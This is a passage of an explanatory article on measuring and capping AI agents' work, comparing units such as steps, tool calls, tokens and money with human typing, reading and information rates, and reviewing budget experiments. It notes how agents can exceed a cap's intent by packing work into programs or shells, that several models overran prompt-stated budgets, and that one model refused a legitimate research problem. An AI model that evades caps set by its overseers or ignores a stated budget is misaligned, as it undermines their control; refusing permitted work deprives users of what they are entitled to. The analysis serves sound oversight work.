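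Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding which of 20 employees overspent on travel. If the model calls the tools directly, it has to read more than 2,000 expense items and add them up itself. A program can make the same requests, add up the expenses and return two or three names. The model does not have to run again after each request, so a program with 20 calls avoids at least 19 passes through the model.

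The saving in tokens is smaller. At the launch in November 2025, Anthropic reported that average use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. In its current guide, the company reports a 38% cut in input tokens on a project-management test with 75 tools, at the same accuracy, and typical savings of 20 to 40% on customers' requests that include 10 to 49 tools. In OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), a financial research company reports using 21% fewer input tokens for the same quality.

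These savings depend on the task. On customer-service tasks where each turn needed only one or two calls in sequence, Anthropic found that programs left the scores unchanged and cost about 8% more. A program helps when a rule is enough to determine what to do with each result. If the model has to reason about one result before choosing the next call, it still needs another step.

Limiting how many different tools an agent has does not limit how much one call can do either. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* describes a system that gives an agent access to the internet company's entire programming interface through two tools, one that searches the available functions and one that runs code that calls them.

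### Several calls in one step

A model can also request several tools in the same step without writing a program. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *W&D* with GPT-5 on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose answers are hard to find on the web. They told the agent before each step how many calls to make, and forced it to answer when it reached a step limit.

| Calls per step | Correct, at most 10 steps | Correct, at most 25 steps | Correct, at most 100 steps |
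|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% | 66% |
| 3 | 48% | 68% | 68% |
| 8 | 56% | 67% | 63% |

With eight calls per step, the agent did as well when capped at 10 steps as it did in up to 25 steps with one call each. However, it made at least 70 calls in those 10 steps, while the agent that made one call at a time needed about 20 for the same accuracy. A cap on calls instead of steps would therefore have favoured the one-call agent.

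Some of the extra calls were useful checks. For a question about university tuition, the tool that summarised web pages failed to load a document and returned a made-up figure. The agent with one call per step accepted it, while the agent with several received different figures and searched again because they disagreed. With a limit of 100 steps, however, eight calls per step gave no advantage over one.

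A model may be limited in how many separate calls it can make at once. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested this with tasks that needed many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made all the calls when a task needed up to 70, but did so in only three-quarters of the tests with 72 calls and in none with 100. When it wrote a program to make the calls instead, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol could make 100 either way. The tools only repeated the model's input, so the experiment shows that models can write 100 correct calls, but not that they can handle 100 real results.

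Patel and colleagues found that below about 26 calls, a program used more tokens than separate requests because the instructions for the program format are long. At 48 calls, separate requests took 5,097 tokens and a program took 3,535.

### The same work in different units

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, measured one set of office tasks in several units. They gave agents 174 jobs at a simulated software company, where the agents wrote code, handled files and sent messages to simulated colleagues. Some agents could call 60 ready-made tools one by one, others could call the same tools only from a program, and a third group had only a shell, which takes typed commands to the operating system and can run any code. In the table, the number of calls is the median for two models together, and the other rows are averages per task for Claude Opus 4.8. The score gives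 partial credit for unfinished jobs.

| Measure | Tools called directly | Tools called from a program | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 14.0 | 8.8 | 12.8 |
| Tokens read | 929,000 | 395,000 | 258,000 |
| Tokens written | 16,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Minutes | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Cost | $1.20 | $0.64 | $0.37 |
| Score | 45% | 53% | 69% |

The agent that wrote programs made the fewest calls. The agent with the shell used the least by every other measure and also did the best work. The order also depends on the model, because GPT-5.5 read fewer tokens when it called tools from a program than when it used the shell. On a second set of tasks, in banking, consulting and law, the shell cut the median number of calls from 13 to 7.5, but Opus 4.8 took about three and a half minutes with or without it.

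The number of tool calls doesn't measure how much each call does. In the software company, the median shell call contained four commands, and more than a quarter of the calls contained loops or similar structures. Programs typically made two tool calls each. The experiment graded the agents on their results, not on how few calls they made, so an agent trained under a strict cap would probably do more in each call.

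### Renaming 500 files

Suppose a user asks an agent to add "2026-" to the front of 500 file names. The agent could list the files and rename one per step, rename them in batches with 50 separate calls in each step, or write a program of about 100 tokens that renames them all. The table compares these methods using invented but plausible figures. The list of files takes 5,000 tokens, each separate request takes 50 and each reply takes 10. A step lasts one second, plus a second for every 100 tokens written. The model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

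| Unit | One file per step | Batches of 50 | One program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 502 | 12 | 2 |
| Tool calls | 501 | 501 | 1 |
| Tokens written | 25,000 | 25,000 | 100 |
| Tokens read, counting each once | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Tokens read, counting repeats | 10 million | 220,000 | 100 |
| Files renamed | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Time | 13 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Money | $51 | $1.70 | under 1 cent |

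The table has two rows for tokens read because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. After 400 renames, it reads the file list and 400 earlier requests before it writes the next one. Providers usually charge less for text that the model has recently processed, so the real bill for the slowest method would be lower than $51. Rereading also accounts for most of the 929,000 tokens that Opus 4.8 read per task in Mak and colleagues' experiment. Anyone who caps tokens read has to decide whether to count the same text each time the model rereads it.

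A cap of 20 steps would stop the agent that renames one file per step after 19 files, but would not affect the other methods. A cap of 100 calls or about 5,000 tokens written would stop both the single renames and the batches after 99 files. None of these caps would stop the program. Only a cap on the number of files renamed would limit all the methods equally.

The result changes if the files are scanned letters and the user wants each one named after its sender and subject. No simple rule gives the new names, so the model has to read the letters. At 400 tokens a letter, it must read 200,000 tokens of new text and write at least 5,000 tokens of names. But it could do this in 11 calls, using ten to run a program that shows it 50 letters at a time and one to run a program that renames all the files. The number of tokens is therefore a better indication of how much judgement the model has exercised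 than the number of calls.

### What each unit limits

| Unit | What it bounds | What it misses | What an agent trained under it would do more of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | How often the model can reconsider after seeing a result | The number and size of calls within a step | Many calls at once, including some just in case |
| Tool call | Separate requests to outside tools | The work done by each request | Long programs and requests for everything at once |
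| Token written | The length of reasoning, requests and programs | The effect of a short command | Terse code that relies on existing software |
| Token read | The information that reaches the model | Data that programs process without showing it to the model | Filtering and summarising in code |
| Operation | Changes such as renaming a file or sending a message | Thinking, and the importance of each change | Operations that change many things at once |
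| Wall-clock time | How long the whole task takes | Work done side by side | Parallel calls and faster models |
| Money | Everything the user pays for | Free resources and changes in price | Work by cheaper models and ordinary programs |

The entries in the last column are mostly inferences from the incentives, because few experiments have trained agents under these caps. Developers already train for some of this behaviour without a cap because it saves money. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to use programmatic tool calling.

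A step cap comes closest to limiting how often the agent can change its mind. The agent with the railway question has to learn the architect's name before it can look for the date of death, so making more calls at once helps little. But a program written by the model can react to what it finds. Anthropic gives the example of one that checks a list of servers and stops at the first that works. Because the model wrote that rule in advance, the program can apply it without another step. A step cap therefore limits how often the model can make a new judgement, while its programs can keep reacting to what they find.

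A fixed cap on tokens, time or money allows more work as models improve. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp for $33.27. Three months later, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.0% for $1.33, so a spending limit set for the older model would pay for 25 times as much of this work with the newer one. Changes to the surrounding software can also increase what a model does with each token. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13% to 38% with about a sixth of the output tokens when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations.

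Operations come closest to what AlphaStar's cap counted, but someone has to define what counts as one. If the user only wants "2026" to appear somewhere in each file's location, the agent can rename the folder, which is one operation that affects all 500 files. One database command can change 500 records, and one message to a mailing list can reach 500 people. StarCraft's designers defined the game's actions when they wrote its rules, but the developer of an office agent would have to define operations for each kind of tool.

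The developer also needs somewhere to count actions. When a program calls tools through Anthropic's system, each call counts separately towards the company's rate limits. OpenAI's system lists each call with the program that made it. A cap on these calls would stop a program from renaming 500 files with 500 requests. In a shell, the operating system does the renaming without further tool calls, so the developer would have to monitor the files directly.

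Another option is to take programs away and leave the agent with a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic does not let programs call its tools for operating a computer or browser, so the model has to request those actions directly. This makes an action more like an order in StarCraft, but the software on the screen still determines how much a click can do. For example, many file managers let a user rename everything in a folder at once.

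## At what rate would a cap be human?

After deciding what to count, a developer still has to set the limit. For StarCraft, DeepMind could draw on professional players and a large archive of recorded games. For research and office work, the closest evidence is measurements of how fast people type, read, speak and use a mouse. Most of these cover seconds or minutes of effort, so they indicate the most a person could do in a day rather than the usual amount.

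### Typing, reading, speaking and pointing

Dhakal, Feit and colleagues tested 168,960 volunteers through a typing website for *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018). Each volunteer memorised 15 sentences, one at a time, and typed each as quickly and accurately as possible. The average speed was 52 words a minute. The fastest tenth averaged 90 and the slowest tenth 21.

An average typist's 52 words a minute is about 1.2 tokens a second, at 0.75 English words per token. At that speed, someone who typed for eight hours without stopping would produce about 33,000 tokens, or 25,000 words.

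That is a high ceiling. No sentence had more than 70 characters, so at the average speed each took at most about 16 seconds to type, and the volunteers could take breaks in between. They were also copying text, a task Dhakal and colleagues chose because it separates moving the hands from deciding what to write, but a researcher has to do both. Nearly two-thirds of the volunteers said they typed for less than two hours a day, and two hours at the test speed would produce about 8,000 tokens. Most of the volunteers were young people interested in improving their typing, so the general population may be slower.

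People read much faster than they type. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. The estimates were 260 for fiction, which has shorter words, and 183 for reading aloud. A summary by Education Progress puts most adults between 175 and 300 for non-fiction, with a ceiling of about 800 under ideal laboratory conditions.

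Speech is faster than typing and slower than silent reading. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites a recommended pace of 160 words a minute for narrating a presentation. The table converts all these speeds the same way.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Tokens in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, slowest tenth | 21 | 0.5 | 13,000 |
| Typing, average | 52 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
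| Typing, fastest tenth | 90 | 2.0 | 57,000 |
| Narrating a presentation | 160 | 3.6 | 102,000 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | 117,000 |
| Reading silently, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 152,000 |

The closest measurements for work on a screen are of pointing with a mouse. Researchers usually express the difficulty of a pointing movement in bits, as log<sub>2</sub>(*D*/*W* + 1), where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. A button whose distance is 15 times its width has a difficulty of 4 bits. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people using a mouse managed between 4.8 and 6.4 bits a second. At 5 bits a second, a person takes 0.8 seconds to reach and click that button, which would allow 36,000 clicks in eight hours. A cap at that rate would not affect an agent that finishes an office job in 14 tool calls. In such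 work, people are slowed mostly by reading the screen and deciding what to do, which a pointing test does not measure.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, who are neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, looked for a single rate that would describe human behaviour of many kinds. They measure how much uncertainty a person's choices settle each second:

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

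Here *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains if an observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Subtracting *H*(*A*|*C*) removes variation that makes no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

Their main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character settles only about one bit of uncertainty. The rate is therefore:

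2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

When typists have to copy random characters, they slow down sharply, which suggests that they rely on this predictability.

Zheng and Meister argue that finger speed does not limit the typist's rate, citing tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In one contest, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, and a record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, taking in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. The competitor then needed about as long to turn the cube as to memorise it. If slow hands were the bottleneck, the turning should have taken far longer. Meister makes the same point in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with The Transmitter, where he says that the rates of perception, movement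 and language all roughly match.

Other tasks gave rates from about 5 to 50 bits a second. A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits a second, and one who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7. A professional StarCraft player making 1,000 actions a minute at the height of battle reached about 17, counting one bit per action, which is generous because many of the actions are redundant. Zheng and Meister consider their estimates reliable to within a factor of two.

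The higher figures depend on what one counts. Zheng and Meister list speech at 39 bits a second, from recordings in 17 languages. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain assembles speech, explains that speakers produce about six syllables a second, and that languages end up with similar information rates because those with faster syllables convey less in each. But the 39-bit figure measures the sounds. For the words, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's range for reading, 28 to 45 bits a second, also looks high. It assumes that a reader takes in seven to nine new letters each time the eyes pause. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, with five characters to a word and one bit to a character, the rate is about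 20 bits a second.

Critics mainly dispute that the figure covers all human behaviour. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski later published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), in *Nature Neuroscience*. However, Sauerbrei found the original argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. A cap on a research agent applies to that kind of work, so the objection matters less here than it would for a robot.

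Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises the more important problem that the estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. A person solving a Rubik's cube may choose only a few turns a second, and the many fine adjustments their hands make are not counted. The measurements also come from people acting through their bodies, so they don't settle whether people process plans or meanings faster internally.

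Ten bits a second would be hard to use directly as a cap, because a simple counter can't detect which of an agent's choices affect the result. But the figure can be used to check the others. At one bit per character, a token carries about 3.75 bits, far below the 17 it would carry if all tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 were equally likely. Ten bits a second is then about 2.7 tokens a second, or 77,000 in eight hours. That is more than twice what the average typist produces and about half of what the average reader reads.

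### How far models exceed these rates

Claude Opus 4.8 averaged between 33 and 63 tokens a second on the office tasks that Mak and colleagues gave it, depending on which tools it had. This is roughly 30 to 55 times the speed of an average typist. The averages divide the tokens it wrote by the total time it took, including time spent waiting for tools, so the model is faster than this while it is writing.

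By the same calculation, the model read between 1,400 and 3,000 tokens a second, about 270 to 570 times a person's reading speed. Most of this was text it had already read at earlier steps, so the gap is smaller for new material, but still large. A person takes about nine and a half minutes to read a 3,000-token web page in full, while a model can process the entire page before it writes its next request.

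A person working at average speeds would take 25 minutes to read the 8,000 tokens of results from the railway question and nearly six minutes to type the agent's 400 tokens. They would probably finish sooner by skimming for the architect's name, so full reading speed is not always the right comparison.

Commercial rate limits are much too loose to keep an agent near human speed. Even Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2, 100,000 output tokens a minute, is about what 1,400 average typists produce.

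### Whose speed, and over what period?

A cap's purpose should determine whose speed it is based on. In a fair contest, the natural choice is the agent's opponent, who may be an expert. To make an agent resemble people in general, a developer would need to vary its speed, because the volunteers' typing speeds had a standard deviation of 20 words a minute. An agent that always typed at exactly the average of 52 words a minute would look odd. If the aim is to limit what the agent can achieve, a developer might start with a slow person's rate and lower it further, since a cap at a champion's speed would do little to restrict it.

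Whether a cap is human also depends on the period it covers. A typing test measures speed in a short burst, which nobody has to sustain for a day. If a developer allows that speed for eight hours, the agent can produce more in a day than any person does. If the developer instead spreads a realistic day's output evenly over eight hours, the agent may be unable to type even one sentence as fast as an ordinary typist.

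Separate limits can also add up to more than one person. Reading at the average speed for eight hours and typing at the average speed for eight hours takes 16 hours. A better test of whether a workload is human is to add the times together:

(words read ÷ 238) + (words written ÷ 52) ≤ minutes available

Even this leaves no time for thinking, searching or rest, so a workload that only just meets the condition is still too much.

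### Should private reasoning count as typing?

The cap depends most on which human rate is applied to the text that a model writes to itself before it acts. Typing speed, 1.2 tokens a second, would be a strict limit, because people do not type their thoughts. Speaking speed would allow 3.6 tokens a second, and silent reading speed would allow 5.3. Over eight hours, the allowance ranges from 33,000 tokens at typing speed to 152,000 at reading speed.

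Zheng and Meister would put the rate of thought near that of speech or typing. They argue that people follow only one train of thought at a time, and point out that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. They think the feeling of a much richer inner life is an illusion that arises because a person could have any of many thoughts in the next second but has only one. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, described the limit in Scientific American as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

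If Jiang is right that the speed of inner thought remains unmeasured, nobody can yet say what a human allowance for reasoning would be. Comparing people and models by token count is also uncertain, because a person can recognise a familiar problem without putting anything into words, and the count leaves out the large amount of computation a model performs to produce each token. A limit based on speech is a reasonable convention, but it rests on a choice to treat reasoning text like speech, not on a measurement of thinking.

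### Bursts and the token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to act rather than units of text, so "permits" is clearer here. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains new ones at a rate of *r*. Each action uses one permit, and the agent has to wait when the bucket is empty. Permits that arrive while the bucket is full are lost.

In any period *T*, the agent can use the permits it has saved, which number at most *b*, and those that arrive during the period, which number at most *rT*. The limit on its actions is therefore:

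actions in time *T* ≤ *b* + *rT*

Suppose two agents each gain one permit a minute. One can save only a single permit and the other can save 60.

| Period | Most actions if *b* = 1 | Most actions if *b* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | 61 |
| 1 hour | 61 | 120 |
| 8 hours | 481 | 540 |

The second agent can do only 12% more than the first over a working day, but 30 times as much in its busiest minute. In a contest, that minute can decide the result, as AlphaStar's combat bursts did. A developer who publishes only the average rate leaves out how much the agent can do in a short burst.

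A human-like bucket has to be small, because someone who rests for an hour cannot then type 3,000 words in a minute. If a person can sustain a rate *r* and reach a higher rate *p* for a short time *t*, the bucket should hold about (*p* − *r*)*t* permits. For example, a typist who averages 52 words a minute but can reach 90 for half a minute needs a bucket of 19 words. An agent could still write those 19 words instantly, so a developer who cares about timing would add a second bucket that refills at the peak rate and holds only one word.

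The same formula covers an action budget. If *r* is zero, the agent starts with *b* permits, gets no more, and can use them at any speed.

### A one-day research assignment

Suppose a user asks one instance (a single running copy of a model) to write a 1,500-word history of the town's railway station, with sources. In this example, a human-level cap lets the agent open up to 30 pages, write up to 3,000 words and work for up to eight hours.

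A page counts whether the agent opens it directly or through a program, and a page of search results counts as one page. The 3,000-word cap covers the report, saved notes, search queries and any programs. Private reasoning does not count, because no measured human rate fits it. The caps apply to totals, so the agent may open all 30 pages in the first minute. They don't limit speed because the user is waiting for a report and nobody is competing with the agent.

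A person could reach these limits within the day. If each page has 3,000 tokens, or 2,250 words, then 30 pages contain 67,500 words, which take 4 hours and 44 minutes to read at the average speed. Typing 3,000 words takes another 58 minutes, which leaves about 2 hours and 20 minutes for searching, thinking, revising and breaks. Someone reading 175 words a minute, the slow end of the normal range, would need nearly 1 hour and 45 minutes more but could still finish in time.

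| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 238 words a minute | Measured, mostly over short tests |
| Typing speed | 52 words a minute | Measured on volunteers copying sentences |
| Words per token | 0.75 | OpenAI's rule of thumb for English |
| Length of a page | 2,250 words | Assumed |
| Pages opened | 30 | Assumed, then checked against reading speed |
| Words written | 3,000 | Assumed, then checked against typing speed |
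| Working time | 8 hours | Assumed, as a conventional working day |
| Private reasoning | No separate cap | A choice, for lack of a measured rate |

The number of pages is the least certain figure in the example. A historian who reads only the relevant third of each page could open 90 in the same time, while one who takes careful notes might open 10. Both rates would be as human as the researcher's.

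The agent would use up its allowances quickly. At 50 tokens a second, it could write its 3,000 words, or 4,000 tokens, in 80 seconds. It could spend almost all of the remaining time reasoning, and would produce about 1.4 million tokens in eight hours at that speed. A person who thought in words at speaking pace all day, without pausing to read or type, would produce about 100,000 tokens.

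## How well do agents perform on small budgets?

The railway researcher's one-day cap is 30 pages and 3,000 words because a person could get through that much in a day. But the cap limits the agent to a person's results only if the agent gets no more out of each page than the person would. Some researchers study this by giving one agent progressively smaller budgets and measuring how far its results fall. Others give agents and people the same budget and compare their results.

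### Ten calls instead of a hundred

Liu and colleagues, the Google-led team that gave its web research agents a separate allowance for each tool, treat work on a budget as an optimisation problem. They look for the agent that answers the most questions correctly without exceeding any allowance:

maximise E<sub>*x*</sub>[**1**{*ŷ*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)}], subject to *c<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) ≤ *b<sub>i</sub>* for every tool *i* and question *x*

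Here *ŷ*(*x*) is the agent's answer to question *x* and *y*(*x*) is the correct one. The bracket is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise, so its average is the agent's accuracy. Measuring accuracy at several budgets shows how much extra calls improve it.

The team capped calls instead of tokens because calls determine how much outside information an agent can reach, and because it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task will need. An agent could still make up for a shortage of calls by processing more text, so the team also calculated what each question cost:

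*C*(*x*) = *c*<sub>token</sub>(*x*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) × *P<sub>i</sub>*

The first term is the price of all the text the model read and wrote, with a discount for text it had recently processed. *P<sub>i</sub>* is the price of one call to tool *i*.

The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, the benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web.

| Calls allowed per tool | Correct | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
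|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 10, with the remaining budget shown | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Increasing the budget tenfold raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Some of that gain may be chance, since the score at 100 calls had a spread of about 1.2 points over three runs. The agent often stopped with most of its budget unused because it had either settled on an answer or got stuck.

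Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 6.3% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training, which was half of what it scored with 100 calls per tool. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, it scored 27.8% without tools and 31.5% with them.

The last row of the table shows results after a small change to the software. The agent received advice at the start on how to search when much or little of its budget was left, and after every tool result it received a count of the calls it had used and had left. With 10 calls per tool, it did as well as the plain agent did with 100, at 31% lower cost. It also opened nearly twice as many pages as the plain agent did under the same limit of 10, so part of the gain came from using more of its allowance.

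A more elaborate version, called BATS, plans around the budget. It sorts the clues in a question into those that could suggest possible answers and those that could only confirm one, and keeps a checklist of what it has tried. When it has a possible answer, it checks each clue against the evidence. It then decides whether to accept the answer, continue the same line of search or try a different one, depending partly on how many calls remain. With 100 calls per tool, BATS scored 24.6%, about twice the plain agent's score, using the same model with no extra training.

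About half of that improvement came from spending calls that the plain agent had left unused. BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its checks, and 24.6% when it started again with whatever budget remained and chose among the answers it found. A budget alone is therefore a poor guide to an agent's performance, because the surrounding software can double the score under the same cap.

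### Budgets for newer models

Newer models have outperformed the ones in that study. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with one call per step, GPT-5 kept two-thirds of its score when its limit fell from 100 steps to 10. With 10 steps, it answered 44% of its BrowseComp questions correctly, far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with 100 calls of each kind, though the two experiments used different software and different samples of questions.

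A budget can also cover a whole batch of questions, so the agent has to decide which ones to use its calls on. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe 500 people, things and terms taken from real chat logs. A judging model checked the facts in each answer and gave it a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the scores of four models whose weights anyone can download, when the researchers let them search for only some of the 500.

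| Model | No searches | At most 20% | At most 40% | At most 80% | Search every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

With a budget of 100 searches for 500 items, GPT-OSS-120B got almost half the benefit of searching for every item. Gemma3-27B got only 15% of that benefit, less than the 20% expected from choosing the 100 items at random. GPT-OSS-120B chose to search for only 30% of the items, so the two looser budgets did not limit it.

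To measure how well a model spends its calls, Wu and colleagues define the value of a search as the difference it makes to the score:

Δ(*x*) = *s*<sub>search</sub>(*x*) − *s*<sub>none</sub>(*x*)

The best use of *K* calls is to spend them on the *K* questions where Δ is largest, skipping any where Δ is zero or negative. An agent can identify these questions only in hindsight, because it doesn't know what a search will return before making it.

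Many searches make the answer worse. When asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour without searching and got a perfect score. After a search that returned mostly pages about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, it wrote about the club instead and scored 0.58. For items that the model already described well without help, searching made 32% of its answers worse.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, gained almost nothing from searching on this task. It scored 0.85 with no searches and 0.86 when it searched every time, though it would have scored 0.94 if it had chosen perfectly when to search. On 314 short factual questions, having to search lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57. On tasks like these, a strict limit on calls would barely weaken a strong model, and could even help it by preventing searches that lower its score.

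Outside help can improve how a model uses a small budget. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed to search. When a model could search for at most 40% of the items, letting the classifier decide raised the scores of five of the six open models by 2 to 5 points out of 100. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited which tools an agent could use instead of how often it could use them. Before each customer-service task, a separate program went through a ranked list of tools and compared the chance that the next one was necessary with its cost. This cut the number of information-gathering tools available to the agent from 7 to 4.4 on average, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

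### Telling a model its budget

These experiments all enforced their limits from outside the model. Wu and colleagues also tested what models do when the limit is only written in the prompt. They told each model that it had $10,000 to spend across the 500 items and that each search cost a fixed amount, which they varied between tests. At $50 a search, for example, the money would pay for 200 searches. Before each item, the prompt gave the number of items finished and searches made so far.

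Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget, even when the prompt stated how many searches remained. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the limit. Gemma3-27B and another version of Qwen3-30B often exceeded it even at prices above $50. None of the models kept to the budget when they had to work out the remaining number themselves.

Wu and colleagues report these overruns for the six open models, which have 3 to 120 billion parameters, but not for GPT-5.5. They also limited each response to 512 tokens, which left the models little room to plan. Leading models may follow a stated budget more closely. But Anthropic warns that Claude can also overrun its token countdown, so the software still has to enforce any firm limit.

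Telling an agent its budget still helps it when the software also enforces the limit, as the running count helped Liu and colleagues' agent. A developer who wants a weak agent might therefore prefer to enforce the cap without telling the agent.

### People and agents with equal computing time

Comparing an agent with a person requires holding both to the same limit, not just varying the agent's budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made this comparison in AI research, using eight open-ended problems such as choosing data to train a language model or predicting people's preferences. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for training AI models, within 120 hours of real time.

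The test measures how well a researcher chooses experiments and learns from them. The people and models being tested described each experiment to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The limit applied to the time the chip was busy. This avoids the problem of counting actions of different sizes, because if a researcher packs five training runs into one experiment, the chip time for all five counts against the limit.

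Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt at each problem became the human standard.

The main measure, the multiplier, is a ratio of computing times. If an expert uses all 40 hours and a model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with the lower score, the ratio uses the time the expert needed to reach that score, and the multiplier is below 1. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed less than three hours, about 7% of the budget, to match its 40-hour score.

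Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, including computing, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay. The comparison favoured people in one respect, because it compared the model's average over six runs per problem with the best human attempt.

The size of the lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because multipliers on individual problems often differed by factors of ten or more. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem from the whole comparison barely changed the model's result.

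The problems also suited the models because each came with a quick and reliable way to score an attempt, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts always had the scores, so the lower figure understates how Opus 5.0 would compare with people who also had to work without them. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

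The models were ahead overall but not in every skill. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and was worse at telling a real improvement from luck. Neither group produced a fundamentally new method. Most of the experts' final entries combined published techniques, as did most of the stronger models'.

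The models could also write as much reasoning as they liked within the 120 hours. The experts had the same 120 hours to think, but a model can produce far more text in that time. The result therefore shows that Opus 5.5, with extensive reasoning between experiments, made better use of them than the experts did.

### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to counting actions the way AlphaStar's cap did. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things. Chollet (2026) reported in March that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

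The score depends on how many actions a player needs. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, at launch each completed level earned the square of the human action count divided by the agent's, up to a maximum of 1:

score = min(1, (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person on a level scores 25% for that level. The organisers also planned a generous action budget, which would stop an agent at five times the human count, when it could earn at most 4%.

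The human action count used for comparison depends on which players are chosen. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and originally used the second-best player on each level as its standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let one lucky run set the standard for everyone else. The foundation now uses the median among people who completed the level, which is easier to match but still leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

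Early models did badly because they misunderstood the games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's review of 160 of their games, identified several common failures. In one, a model correctly saw the immediate effect of an action but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

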